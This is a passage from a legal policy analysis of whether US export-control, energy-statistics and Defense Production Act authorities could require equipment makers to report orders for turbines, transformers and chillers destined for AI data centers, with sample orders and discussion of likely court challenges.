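But the supercomputer rule covers only some of that equipment. The current rule is in section 744.23 of the EAR, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Its supercomputer paragraph requires a license for specified chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components when the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because all of these products are on the control list and an EAR99 chiller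 isn't, the chiller's maker doesn't need a license under that paragraph even if it knows which supercomputer the chiller will cool.

Another paragraph of section 744.23 does cover unlisted goods, including "any items subject to the EAR" that the exporter knows will help develop or produce chips at an advanced chip factory in the same countries. An American company selling a transformer for such a factory might therefore have to apply for a license. Its application would tell BIS about a site that makes chips, not one that runs AI models.

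For an AI site, BIS would have to rely on its letters. Section 744.23 lets it require a license by letter for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if there is an unacceptable risk that a particular end user will use it for one of the section's listed purposes. These include operating a supercomputer, which requires cooling. The government has the better argument that a letter could cover chillers, because the letter provision refers to the section's end uses and applies to "any item". A chiller maker could object that the supercomputer paragraph is limited to chips and computers.

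Even so, letters under this section would probably produce few reports. BIS reviews most license applications for these destinations with a presumption of denial, so a chiller maker has little reason to apply. The section also does little for order 3, because the United Arab Emirates is not under a US arms embargo and the section's rules on Chinese-owned companies in other countries mainly concern advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS would need evidence of diversion to China, or a new rule, to send the chiller maker a letter about an Emirati campus.

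### Whether the Act reaches domestic sales

To support a reporting rule on domestic orders, the government would start from the information clause, which covers information from US persons and does not mention exports. Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, so BIS has jurisdiction over a turbine in Texas, which its owner could later ship abroad. The Act also tells BIS to "monitor shipments and other means of transfer" without requiring that they cross a border. Finally, one of the Act's purposes is to strengthen the defense industrial base, and BIS can't do that without knowing who has ordered the output of American factories.

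The weakness in this argument is that each of these powers exists to carry out the Act, which regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and Congress defined an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A final clause lets the secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, but such action must still serve to control the same three movements. The risk of diversion is also a poor reason to register every domestic order, since few buyers would order a turbine years in advance, install it in Texas and then smuggle it out of the country.

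The Act regulates some activities of US persons that involve no export, but only those on a closed list set by Congress: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, factories for chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The list doesn't cover building a commercial AI site in Texas. If a foreign intelligence service were the tenant, BIS might be able to regulate an American company's support for it, but that would justify questions about that one customer, not a general register.

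A court would therefore probably reject a standing rule that required reports of domestic orders. The government would also have to explain why it needed the export law when Congress had given the same department the power under Section 705 to study domestic industry.

Two narrower routes to domestic records are more plausible. One is a subpoena, which BIS can issue to "any person" to enforce the Act, and a federal court can punish refusal as contempt. If investigators suspected that a Texas dealer was buying chillers to ship them illegally to a listed company, they could demand the maker's records of its sales to that dealer. They might need those records because the maker may sell through distributors, as the manufacturer in the brush case did.

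The other route would become available if BIS began requiring licenses for large turbine exports. The Act bars exports that would significantly harm the defense industrial base, for example by making an American product less available to the Pentagon, and applicants must provide the information needed to judge this. BIS could reasonably ask a turbine maker which domestic deliveries an export would delay. The answer might identify some U.S. AI sites, but requiring licenses for ordinary turbines would be a drastic way to get that information.

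### Sample order 3, from quote to shipment

The timeline below assumes that the American chillers for the Emirati campus take 40 weeks to deliver, slightly less than the 44 weeks Wood Mackenzie found for switchgear, and that they travel by sea and need no license.

| Time | Event | What the maker must do | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week −8 | The project company asks for a quote | Check that the buyer isn't on a restricted list | Nothing |
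| Week 0 | The parties sign the order | Keep the contract and correspondence | Nothing |
| Weeks 1 to 39 | The factory builds the chillers | Follow up any warning signs about the buyer or the use | Nothing |
| Week 40 | The chillers go to the port | Make sure the export filing is in at least 24 hours before loading | Seller, consignee, destination, goods, value and ship |
| After delivery | The campus installs the chillers | Keep the records for five years | More details, if BIS asks for them |

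The government learns about this order 40 weeks after the maker does. The delay can be slightly longer for some approved exporters, who may file up to five days after departure. For an exported American turbine with a five-year wait, the filing would arrive about five years after the order.

By week 40 the filing may not reveal anything new, because chillers usually arrive while a site is under construction, and Epoch AI's database may already include the site by then. The filing could help confirm the buyer, but it would name only the project company, or perhaps its contractor. If the chillers went out in several shipments, BIS would also have to add up several filings to find the order's size.

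The maker may know more than it files. BIS's know-your-customer guidance tells exporters to look into warning signs and not to avoid information that comes to them in the normal course of business. But without a warning sign, they generally don't have to check what a customer tells them. A chiller maker can accept that its buyer runs a data center without asking who will rent the computers. A reporting rule that relied on this guidance would therefore collect whatever the project company chose to tell the maker.

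A new section of Part 743 could require a report 30 days after the order, giving the site address, the cooling capacity and the expected user of the computers. BIS would learn about the campus in about week 4 instead of week 40. If BIS also required updates, the maker would have to report a tenant that appeared later. BIS might learn the tenant's name anyway from an application to export AI chips to the campus, but chips usually arrive near the end of construction.

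### The other sample orders

For order 1, the American turbine bound for Texas, the maker does not have to file an export report or anything else with BIS under the EAR. BIS could obtain the order file only through an investigation, or indirectly through a license application for some other turbine.

Order 2, the Korean transformer, comes into the United States, so it isn't an export. It isn't a reexport either, even if it contains American parts, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. The transformer becomes subject to the EAR when it arrives, but that matters only if the owner later sends it abroad.

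The German transformer in order 4 and the German turbine in order 5 may fall under the EAR because of their American parts. A foreign-made product generally falls under the EAR if controlled US-origin parts make up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few destinations under strict US embargoes, but Sweden and Malaysia are not among them.

The requirement that parts be "controlled" excludes more equipment than the percentage threshold does. A part counts only if it would need a license for export to the final destination. Suppose American insulation, pumps and control panels made up 30% of the value of the transformer bound for Sweden. If all of them were EAR99, none would normally need a license for Sweden, so the controlled share would be zero and the transformer would fall outside the EAR. The American suppliers' export filings for shipping those parts to Germany would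 name the German factory, but would not identify an AI campus in Sweden.

A turbine could have more sensitive American parts, so its maker would have to do the calculation. Part 734 sets no minimum share for certain controlled American turbine technology, such as blade technology, so that technology stays under the EAR when a foreign company mixes it with its own. This doesn't automatically bring the finished turbine under the EAR. The general rule on foreign products made with American technology applies only if the product itself is on the list for national security reasons, and an ordinary power turbine isn't.

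If order 5 fell under the EAR, the shipment from Germany to Malaysia would be a reexport. A reexport needs no US export filing, and an EAR99 turbine for an ordinary Malaysian customer would need no license, so BIS would still not learn of the shipment unless it wrote a new reporting rule. Such a rule could cover American-made turbines that dealers resell from one foreign country to another. For a turbine made in Germany, the German authorities are in a much better position to ask for reports, and the EU's export rules include a catch-all control on unlisted goods.

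## US energy and statistics laws

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Energy Department, already requires thousands of companies to report on power plants, fuel and electricity sales. Its powers cover domestic business, do not expire and do not depend on the president declaring an emergency. EIA could probably make the American turbine maker in sample order 1 report the sale. It is less certain that it could give the buyer's name to officials who want to find AI sites, because it collects some data under a promise of confidentiality.

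### Who has to answer EIA

EIA relies mainly on section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Arab oil embargo. The section covers people who own or operate business premises and are "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". EIA can require them to file periodic reports and answer questionnaires, under oath if it chooses. It can also inspect premises, copy records and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce.

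A turbine maker could argue that it supplies machines, not energy. The rest of the section gives that argument some support, since it lets inspectors sample "fuels or energy sources" and tells EIA to be lenient with small petroleum dealers. The government would reply that "any phase" is broad, and that a power plant can't supply electricity until its turbine is built. Congress also covered large energy users, so it meant the section to apply to more than fuel companies. The government's reading seems better for turbines, which generate electricity, and for transformers and switchgear, which deliver it.

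The argument is much weaker for chillers, which only consume electricity. An AI campus is a major energy consumer, so EIA can ask its operator about the cooling plant, but that doesn't make the chiller's manufacturer a major consumer. A chiller factory may use a lot of power, which would justify questions about its own energy use. In May, EIA (2026) proposed an annual survey of that kind for manufacturers, Form EIA-847.

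Another 1974 law, the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act, partly fills this gap. Section 11 lets EIA impose standing reporting rules only on businesses that produce, process or refine energy resources, move them by pipeline, or distribute them above the retail level, according to the U.S. Code. Turbine and chiller makers aren't on that list, but the same section lets EIA send written questions to "any person" by "general or special order". The questions must concern energy information, which includes energy consumption and related matters such as capital investment and corporate structure. Information about a customer's order for chillers to cool a 500-megawatt campus arguably qualifies.

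EIA might try to use such an order as a standing rule by requiring answers every quarter. A chiller maker could object that Congress listed which businesses officials can require to report by rule, and that the list would be pointless if an order could impose the same duty on anyone. This objection is strong against a permanent register but not against a one-off survey.

Both laws also limit what EIA can ask about. EIA could easily defend asking for a turbine's buyer, capacity, site and delivery date, which all help it forecast the power supply. It could ask who owns the project company, since the definition of energy information includes "proprietary relationships". It would have more trouble explaining why an energy agency needs to know which AI developer will rent the computers, and what the developer would do with them has nothing to do with energy statistics.

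The penalties for withholding energy information are small. The statute sets a maximum civil fine of $2,500 for each violation and a criminal fine of $5,000 for each willful one, with no prison term (U.S. Code). Inflation adjustments have since raised the civil fine above $10,000, and according to EIA's forms it can apply for each day of delay. A year of not reporting could therefore cost a company more than $3.6 million, which is under 0.4% of a $1 billion turbine order. An injunction is a stronger tool for the government, since a company that defies a court order risks contempt.

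### Reports from solar module makers

EIA has used section 13 before to collect data from equipment makers. Its Photovoltaic Module Shipments Report, Form EIA-63B, required manufacturers and importers of solar modules to report how much capacity they shipped. Like EIA's other compulsory forms, it cited 15 U.S.C. 772(b), the paragraph of section 13 on periodic reports. Gas turbines, like solar modules, are factory-made products that generate electricity once installed.

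The form is a much weaker precedent for a list of customers. Companies reported their module shipments by destination state and by sector, such as homes, businesses or power companies, but did not name the buyers. If turbine makers answered the same questions, EIA would learn how many megawatts went to commercial users in Texas, but not to which campus. The form also covered shipments, and a large turbine ships years after it is ordered. Section 13 mentions "projections" among the data that EIA can demand, so EIA could probably ask about undelivered orders too.

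In August 2025, EIA (2025) proposed discontinuing the form because the data no longer justified the burden of collecting and publishing them. That reason doesn't suggest any doubt about EIA's legal power. EIA once ran similar surveys of companies that made solar thermal collectors and geothermal heat pumps. Heat pumps run on electricity, as chillers do, though EIA was interested in them as a way to use renewable heat from the ground.

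EIA has shown interest in other suppliers. In February 2026 it began pilot studies on graphite, vanadium and zirconium, which it described as critical to the energy sector (EIA (2026)). Participation is voluntary, so the studies don't test how far up a supply chain EIA can require reports under section 13.

### The cryptocurrency-mining survey

EIA's first attempt to survey large computing sites failed within a month. In early 2024 it ordered about 80 commercial cryptocurrency miners, which run warehouses of specialized computers, to report monthly on their electricity use, power suppliers and machines. EIA had estimated that cryptocurrency miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. The failure shows that a procedural mistake can defeat a reporting duty even if the agency has the power to impose it.

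The mistake concerned the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which also governs BIS's surveys. An agency normally publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the public has another 30 days to comment. If OMB approves, it assigns a control number valid for up to three years.

An agency can skip the comment periods in an emergency, for example if the normal procedure would probably lead to public harm. OMB's approval then lasts at most 180 days. EIA argued that a rise of about 50% in Bitcoin's price over three months was encouraging more mining, and that cold weather was already straining the grid. OMB approved the request on January 26, 2024. Two weeks later, with the survey under way, EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) invited comments on continuing it.

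Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner with large sites in Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22 in federal court in Waco. They called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He found that the miners would probably succeed in showing EIA's facts didn't justify an emergency. He also accepted that answering the survey would cause harm that a later ruling couldn't undo, because the miners couldn't recover their costs and would have to reveal proprietary information.

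The parties settled on March 1. EIA agreed to drop the emergency survey, destroy any answers it had already received, and publish a new notice with 60 days for comments. The Energy Department paid about $2,200 of the plaintiffs' legal expenses. The court never decided whether section 13 covers cryptocurrency miners. Albright's order was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so it is limited authority on what counts as an emergency.

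A supplier register would be even harder to defend as an emergency. Most large turbines ordered today will not run for years, so the government could rarely claim that it had no time for public comment. It would have a better case if it surveyed chillers and switchgear, which arrive sooner, or had specific evidence of a dangerous site. BIS avoided this problem when it surveyed AI developers in January 2024, because OMB had already cleared its industry surveys.

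The Act also bars agencies from penalizing anyone for failing to answer a form that lacks a valid control number, and a company can raise this defense at any stage of a case. The miners couldn't use it because their form had a number, so they had to challenge the form's approval. Courts have refused to apply the defense where Congress imposed the duty, as with tax returns. If Congress wrote a supplier reporting duty into a statute, a missing control number would be less likely to block enforcement than if an agency created the duty with a questionnaire.

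### The data center surveys of 2026

EIA moved more slowly on data centers. On March 25, 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, one each in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It asked 196 companies to each report on at least one data center in the region. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that OMB had approved the pilots under a general clearance for testing questions, which requires answers to be voluntary. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

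The pilots covered electricity use, cooling, servers and on-site power generation. EIA said it could publish research based on them, but that they would not be official statistics. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results as of late November.

On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every US data center whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least one megawatt. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, taking companies 12,200 hours in total. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA wants to run the survey later that year.

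According to Voltgrid News, the notice does not state whether the survey would be mandatory, although EIA had told Warren that it planned a mandatory one. EIA has a good legal basis for requiring responses, because data centers of this size are plausibly engaged in "major energy consumption". This is less clear for a one-megawatt site than for a 500-megawatt campus.

Form EIA-872 would add little early warning because it would collect data for the previous year, so a new campus might first appear about a year after it opened. But it would count sites more completely than outside researchers can. A Harvard-led study cataloged 403 very large US data centers from their locations and building footprints, and estimated that the 142 in Virginia use about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, says data centers use 28% of the electricity its Virginia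 subsidiary sells (Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*). At least some of the difference is because the study covered only very large sites that its researchers could verify.

On December 1 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make EIA add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its annual report from electricity companies, according to 商傳媒. 商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a new large-load register for PJM, the largest grid in the eastern United States. Utilities there must report customers that draw 50 megawatts or more. Such a register would identify big sites by their electricity demand, without requiring information from equipment makers, but it could miss a campus that generates all its own power.

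### What officials may do with the answers

The Census Bureau also has clear authority to collect data from equipment makers. Every five years, its economic census requires manufacturers to report the value of what they ship by type of product, so the Bureau can estimate the value of the transformers American factories sell. But Title 13, the law that governs the Bureau, allows it to use the answers only for statistics. It can't publish figures that would identify a company, and only its sworn staff can see an individual return. An employee who leaks one faces up to five years in prison.

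In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand copies of census forms that companies had kept in their own files. Congress responded in 1962 by protecting those copies too. The protection doesn't cover the records a company used to fill in the form. BIS could therefore still use Section 705 to demand the order book of a turbine maker that had reported its totals to the Census Bureau, but it couldn't learn from the Bureau which company to ask.

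EIA's own statutes are far less strict about confidentiality. The 1974 law provides for sharing even trade secrets with other federal agencies "for official use upon request", as long as the recipients keep them confidential (U.S. Code). In the early 1990s, the Justice Department concluded that EIA had to hand over companies' survey answers when the department's antitrust lawyers asked for them. EIA had wanted the answers used only for statistics, because companies that fear an investigation may answer less candidly.

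The Freedom of Information Act also applies to data collected under section 13, so journalists and competitors can request them, although the government can withhold trade secrets (U.S. Code). A turbine maker would claim that its customer list is a trade secret. It would have to convince EIA of that under section 11, and even then EIA could give the list to the Attorney General, several other agencies and committees of Congress.

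Congress changed the law in 2002 with the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which it reenacted in 2018. If EIA promises a company that it will use an answer only for statistics, the promise is binding. No other agency can then use the answer to regulate or investigate the company without the company's consent, and breaking the promise is a crime. EIA decides whether to make the promise when it designs each form. It made the promise for Form EIA-872, its survey of data centers, so the survey would produce national totals but no list that officials could use to inspect a site.

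Outside researchers can sometimes use protected survey answers under security agreements, and EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* describes this access as a way to support evidence for policy. An AI researcher might use the answers to estimate how much computing power American sites could hold, but could not tell a regulator which company owned the largest site.

If the government wanted to use turbine orders to locate AI sites, EIA would have to collect them without promising to use the data only for statistics. It could lawfully do so, as it already publishes data on individual power plants. But suppliers would probably resist more, and companies might become less candid in EIA's other surveys if they came to see it as an investigator. An agency that already regulates industry, such as BIS, would risk less by collecting the orders.

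### Sample orders 1 and 2

| Who could report | Order 1: US turbine to Texas | Order 2: Korean transformer to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, on a new EIA form | Good legal case against the maker | Good case against the importer, less certain for the Korean maker |
| The project company, as a power producer | Already has to report if the plant is grid-connected | Would not have to report the transformer |
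| The project company, as a data center operator | Would report energy use after opening, under a promise of confidentiality | The same |
| The local utility | Could report a large customer, but not an off-grid site | The same |

For order 1, EIA might not need a report from the turbine maker. Power plant owners must report existing and planned generators on Form EIA-860, in some cases up to ten years before the planned ones start. A monthly version covers generators due to start within 12 months. Owners give the plant's location, capacity and expected start date, and EIA publishes most of this. If the Texas campus has a grid connection, EIA could learn about the turbine from the project company, perhaps years before it runs.

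The form has two gaps that matter for AI sites. It generally applies only to plants with a grid connection, so a campus that runs entirely on its own turbines may not have to file. A developer that has reserved a turbine production slot but hasn't chosen a site also has no plant to report. A form for turbine makers could cover both cases, which would help EIA answer an objection under the Paperwork Reduction Act that it was collecting the same data twice. Even when an owner files, EIA may not learn that the planned gas plant will power AI.

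Texas has tried to fill some of the gaps itself. After a directive from the governor, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, surveyed more than 400 data center projects with over 250 questions. Some 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked the developers for permission to publish their energy use and coordinates. By December 3, only six had indicated they would agree, and ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of the exact location. Developers seem willing to tell a grid operator about their sites but much less willing to let others know where they are, so a federal register that shared addresses would probably meet the same resistance.

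For order 2, EIA has no form that tracks individual transformers. It could write one modeled on the solar report, which covered importers as well as manufacturers, and ask for the buyer and site of each large unit. The importer is in the United States and, on the government's reading, takes part in a phase of energy supply by importing equipment that delivers electricity. If the project company imports the transformer itself, EIA's case is even easier, because the campus will be a major energy consumer. EIA could ask the company about the transformer and its expected load in one questionnaire.

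EIA would find it harder to make the Korean maker report. Section 11 covers companies "wherever situated" that do business in the United States, directly or through companies they control, so it would cover a maker with an American sales office. A maker that sold a single transformer from Korea could dispute whether that counted as doing business there, and EIA would struggle to collect a fine from it. Customs officials will already have a record of the import, so EIA would gain most by asking where the transformer will go and how much power the site will draw, which the record leaves out.

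## Where US courts might object

Suppose BIS adopts a rule requiring every US maker of large transformers, gas turbines and chillers to file quarterly reports of every order above a stated size, including the customer's name. It relies on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the federal law that best covers domestic sales of all three products, and Congress has renewed the Act in time. If a turbine maker and a trade association sued, their best argument would be that the Act doesn't authorize the rule. Their constitutional objections would be weaker, and BIS could answer most of them by drafting the rule carefully.

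### Does the Act authorize the rule?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside any agency action that goes beyond the power Congress granted. From 1984, judges deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what the law means. BIS must now persuade the court that the best reading of Section 705 allows permanent reports, not just that this reading is reasonable. This makes the dispute over recurring reports, which began with the 2024 proposal, more important.

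BIS would still have some room for judgment. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency discretion, and a word such as "appropriate" can leave the agency flexibility. Section 705 covers information that is, in the president's discretion, "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The suppliers would therefore have to show that a register of orders falls outside the administration of the Act, not just that BIS could manage without one.

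Some courts read such words more strictly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down a Commerce Department rule that made charter fishing boats carry tracking devices. It held that the words "necessary and appropriate" in the fisheries law limited the department's power. A supplier based in Texas could sue in that circuit and cite the decision against BIS.

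#### A close parallel from real estate

In 2024 the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted a similar rule. It required title companies and others involved in home sales to report purchases at any price if the buyer was a company or a trust and did not use a loan, with a few exceptions. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and first-year compliance costs of $428 million to $690 million.

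In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), a federal court in the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule, cancelling it for everyone, not only the company that sued. The law lets Treasury require reports of "any suspicious transaction". FinCEN argued that criminals often buy homes with cash through companies, and that 42% of the purchases reported under earlier orders covering certain cities involved people or companies that banks and others had already flagged. The court replied that some criminals use nearly every kind of transaction, and that honest buyers also pay cash to avoid interest and use companies to limit their liability. FinCEN also relied on a provision about "procedures" for financial businesses, but the court held that it didn't authorize these reports either.

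Other judges disagree with *Flowers*. A month earlier, Judge Wendy Berger in Florida upheld the same rule in a case brought by the title insurer Fidelity. According to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, she found that FinCEN could treat a whole category of purchases as suspicious and rely on its experience with the city orders. Mondaq's *Federal District Court Vacates FinCEN's Final Residential Real Estate Rule* (2026) lists a third ruling, from northern Texas, that also differs from *Flowers*. The government appealed *Flowers* to the Fifth Circuit in May, according to Texas Scorecard's *Court Strikes Down Federal Rule Mandating Spying on Non-Financed Home Transfers* (2026). Fidelity had already appealed its loss to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the two appeals courts could reach opposite results.

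BIS has a better statute than FinCEN because Section 705 mentions reports and has no limiting word as narrow as "suspicious". The reasoning in *Flowers* would still be a problem, because it requires an agency to connect everything its rule covers to the purpose of the law. For turbines and transformers, BIS could make that connection through the Act's system of delivery priorities. For chillers, a court could strike down the reports unless BIS had evidence that data center orders delay machines for military bases or other critical sites. BIS should write the rule so that if a court strikes down the duty for one product, the others remain in force.

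A court can uphold a rule only on the grounds the agency gave when adopting it. FinCEN had mentioned the procedures provision in a footnote, without analysis. The Texas court rejected FinCEN's reliance on the provision on the merits, so it didn't have to decide whether FinCEN had raised it too late. BIS should explain the connection to delivery priorities in the rule itself, because its lawyers may not be able to add that explanation during a lawsuit.

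#### Major questions

Suppliers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which Chief Justice Roberts relied on in the tariff case when he demanded clear words from Congress. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine against a plan to shift US electricity generation away from coal, the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, and a vaccination-or-testing requirement for 84 million workers. Suppliers would argue that AI policy is just as important, and that BIS was using a Korean War law to take the first step toward controlling where companies build AI.

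The government would answer that the doctrine concerns the power an agency exercises, and here the agency is only asking for information. A rule for equipment makers might take several times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected of AI developers in 2024 and still be tiny compared with the student debt plan. Section 705 also expressly covers reports, textual support of the kind the government lacked for its tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

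It is unclear whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security laws at all. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it in that field. In the tariff case, only three justices supported applying it to emergency laws. The objection would be much stronger if BIS did more than require reports, for example by barring suppliers from delivering equipment until it had approved the site.

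#### Nondelegation

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing it to someone else. Congress may still let an agency fill in details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court restated that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Court voted six to three to uphold the system under which telecommunications companies pay into a fund for phone and internet service in places such as rural areas and schools.

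Section 705 of the Defense Production Act should easily survive a nondelegation challenge, because the Act states its defense policy and officials may collect only information that helps administer it. The Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In his concurrence in that case, as quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Justice Kavanaugh ties the discretion an agency may have to the scope of its power. Collecting order data is a narrow power compared with setting fees for a whole industry.

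Suppliers could still use the nondelegation doctrine to argue for a narrow reading of the Defense Production Act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that Justice Kagan's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly. A judge who found "any person" and "appropriate" in Section 705 worryingly broad would probably also read the section narrowly, holding that it allows studies but not permanent registers, instead of striking it down.

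### Public comments and arbitrary rules

An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, take comments and respond to the important ones. A court can also set aside the final rule as arbitrary if the agency's reasoning is poor. Congress has exempted some of the laws in question from parts of this process.

| Legal basis | Must the agency take comments first? | Can a company challenge the rule as arbitrary? |
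|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, for at least 30 days, unless an urgent temporary rule is necessary | Yes |
| IEEPA | Not if the rule involves foreign affairs | Yes |
| Export Control Reform Act | No | Not under the Administrative Procedure Act |
| EIA's energy statutes | Yes, at least under the Paperwork Reduction Act | Yes |

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under the Act from the ordinary rulemaking procedure but imposes a similar one. The agency must publish the rule, allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing. In urgent circumstances it can issue a temporary rule without taking comments first, but it must take them before making the rule final. A register of turbine orders would rarely be that urgent. Section 709 leaves the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review in place, so suppliers could still challenge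 the rule as arbitrary.

To issue rules under IEEPA without a public comment period, agencies usually rely on an exception for "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The Treasury Department uses it for sanctions. It would fit a rule about transformers from countries covered by a declared threat, but it would be hard to justify for American turbines sold to American buyers. Some courts also want evidence that a comment period would have harmed foreign relations. The exception covers only procedure, so a court could still find the rule arbitrary.

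The Export Control Reform Act gives an agency the most protection, because it exempts BIS from both the rulemaking procedure and the ordinary chapter on judicial review. An exporter could still bring a constitutional claim, since the Supreme Court won't read a law to bar one unless the wording is very clear. It could also argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, but in 2025 the Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass. Despite this protection, putting a domestic register into the export rules would be a mistake, because the export law regulates domestic sales so little that a supplier facing a penalty would have a good defense.

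EIA and BIS must also follow the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law behind the court order that halted EIA's cryptocurrency-mining survey.

#### The stated reason must be the real one

To survive a challenge to its reasoning, BIS would have to examine the relevant facts and explain how they led to its choices. Suppliers would ask why the threshold for turbines is 100 megawatts and not 50, and why they must report every quarter when a transformer takes more than two years to arrive. They would also ask why BIS can't use the data EIA already collects on planned power plants. BIS has a good answer on quarterly reporting, because buyers reserve and resell production slots within months, and on EIA's data, because EIA's form doesn't cover plants with no grid connection.

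BIS would have more trouble explaining why it wants the register. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had already decided to add the question and then looked for a department to request it. The Court agreed that he had the legal power to ask the question but rejected his explanation as contrived.

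A BIS register could begin in a similar way, with a request from another department. Suppose BIS wrote that it needed the orders to manage delivery queues, while its officials discussed mapping AI sites in emails. The suppliers would have a very good argument that the stated reason was a pretext, and they might obtain the emails, because judges can order an agency to disclose more of its records when they see strong signs of bad faith. BIS could avoid this problem by stating both purposes, but that would weaken its case that the Defense Production Act authorizes the rule, because a court will more easily connect the Act to delivery queues than to a map of AI sites. The best compromise is probably to justify the mapping in the Act's own terms, by describing AI sites as users of equipment and computing that the armed forces also need.

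### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "papers", and courts have long treated a company's business records as papers. A demand for records can count as a search even if no official enters the building. The Supreme Court's older cases set a low bar for finding such a demand reasonable.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission demand that salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court said that an agency may investigate out of nothing more than "official curiosity", but its demand must fall within its authority, not be too indefinite, and seek reasonably relevant information. A rule that asks for the buyer, size and delivery date of each large order would pass this test if the Act authorizes it.

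*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is a closer precedent because it concerned a standing duty to report on customers. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, including the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number, even if they did not suspect the customer of anything. The Court upheld the duty because the information was limited and concerned transactions that Congress believed criminals misused. Suppliers would point out that Congress has made no such finding about turbine orders. They could also cite Justices Powell and Blackmun, who joined the majority but warned that significantly extending the reports would raise substantial constitutional questions.

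*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city ordinance that made hotels keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court held that a business must have an opportunity for a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. An administrative subpoena would satisfy this requirement, since the recipient can object in court before obeying.

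#### The Airbnb injunction

New York City went further than Los Angeles. In 2018 it passed a law requiring home-rental platforms to give the city a monthly report on every short-term rental, so that it could find illegal ones. The report had to include the host's name, address, phone number and email, the nights rented, the fees and the payment account details. In early 2019 Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily blocked the law before it took effect, in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*

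In the city's favor, the judge noted that the law involved no entry into the platforms' offices, and that it specified exactly which data they had to report, so officials couldn't pick on one company. But he called its scale "breathtaking". It would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016, and it had no end date. He compared it to sending every platform an identical subpoena every month forever, whether or not the city suspected anyone. The city had sent the two platforms that sued a total of only 15 targeted subpoenas, so it couldn't show that ordinary methods had failed. The law also gave platforms no way to object before a neutral decision-maker, and he doubted that the reports would be reasonable even if it had.

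#### The same reasoning applied to equipment suppliers

Turbine and chiller makers would have much the same protected interest as Airbnb. The city had argued that the data belonged to the hosts, but Engelmayer held that a platform has its own interest in hiding customer records from competitors and keeping customers' trust. A turbine maker's order book is probably more sensitive, because it would show a rival which buyers are waiting and for how long. The government also couldn't claim that a history of close regulation leaves suppliers with little privacy. According to Engelmayer, courts have accepted that argument only for mining, firearms, liquor and junkyards.

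The supplier rule would collect far less data than New York's law. Large turbines have so few buyers that GE Vernova's quarterly report might name only a few dozen companies, and few entries would concern private individuals. But a threshold low enough to include chillers for hospitals and offices would add thousands of ordinary customers to the register and make the rule much more like New York's.

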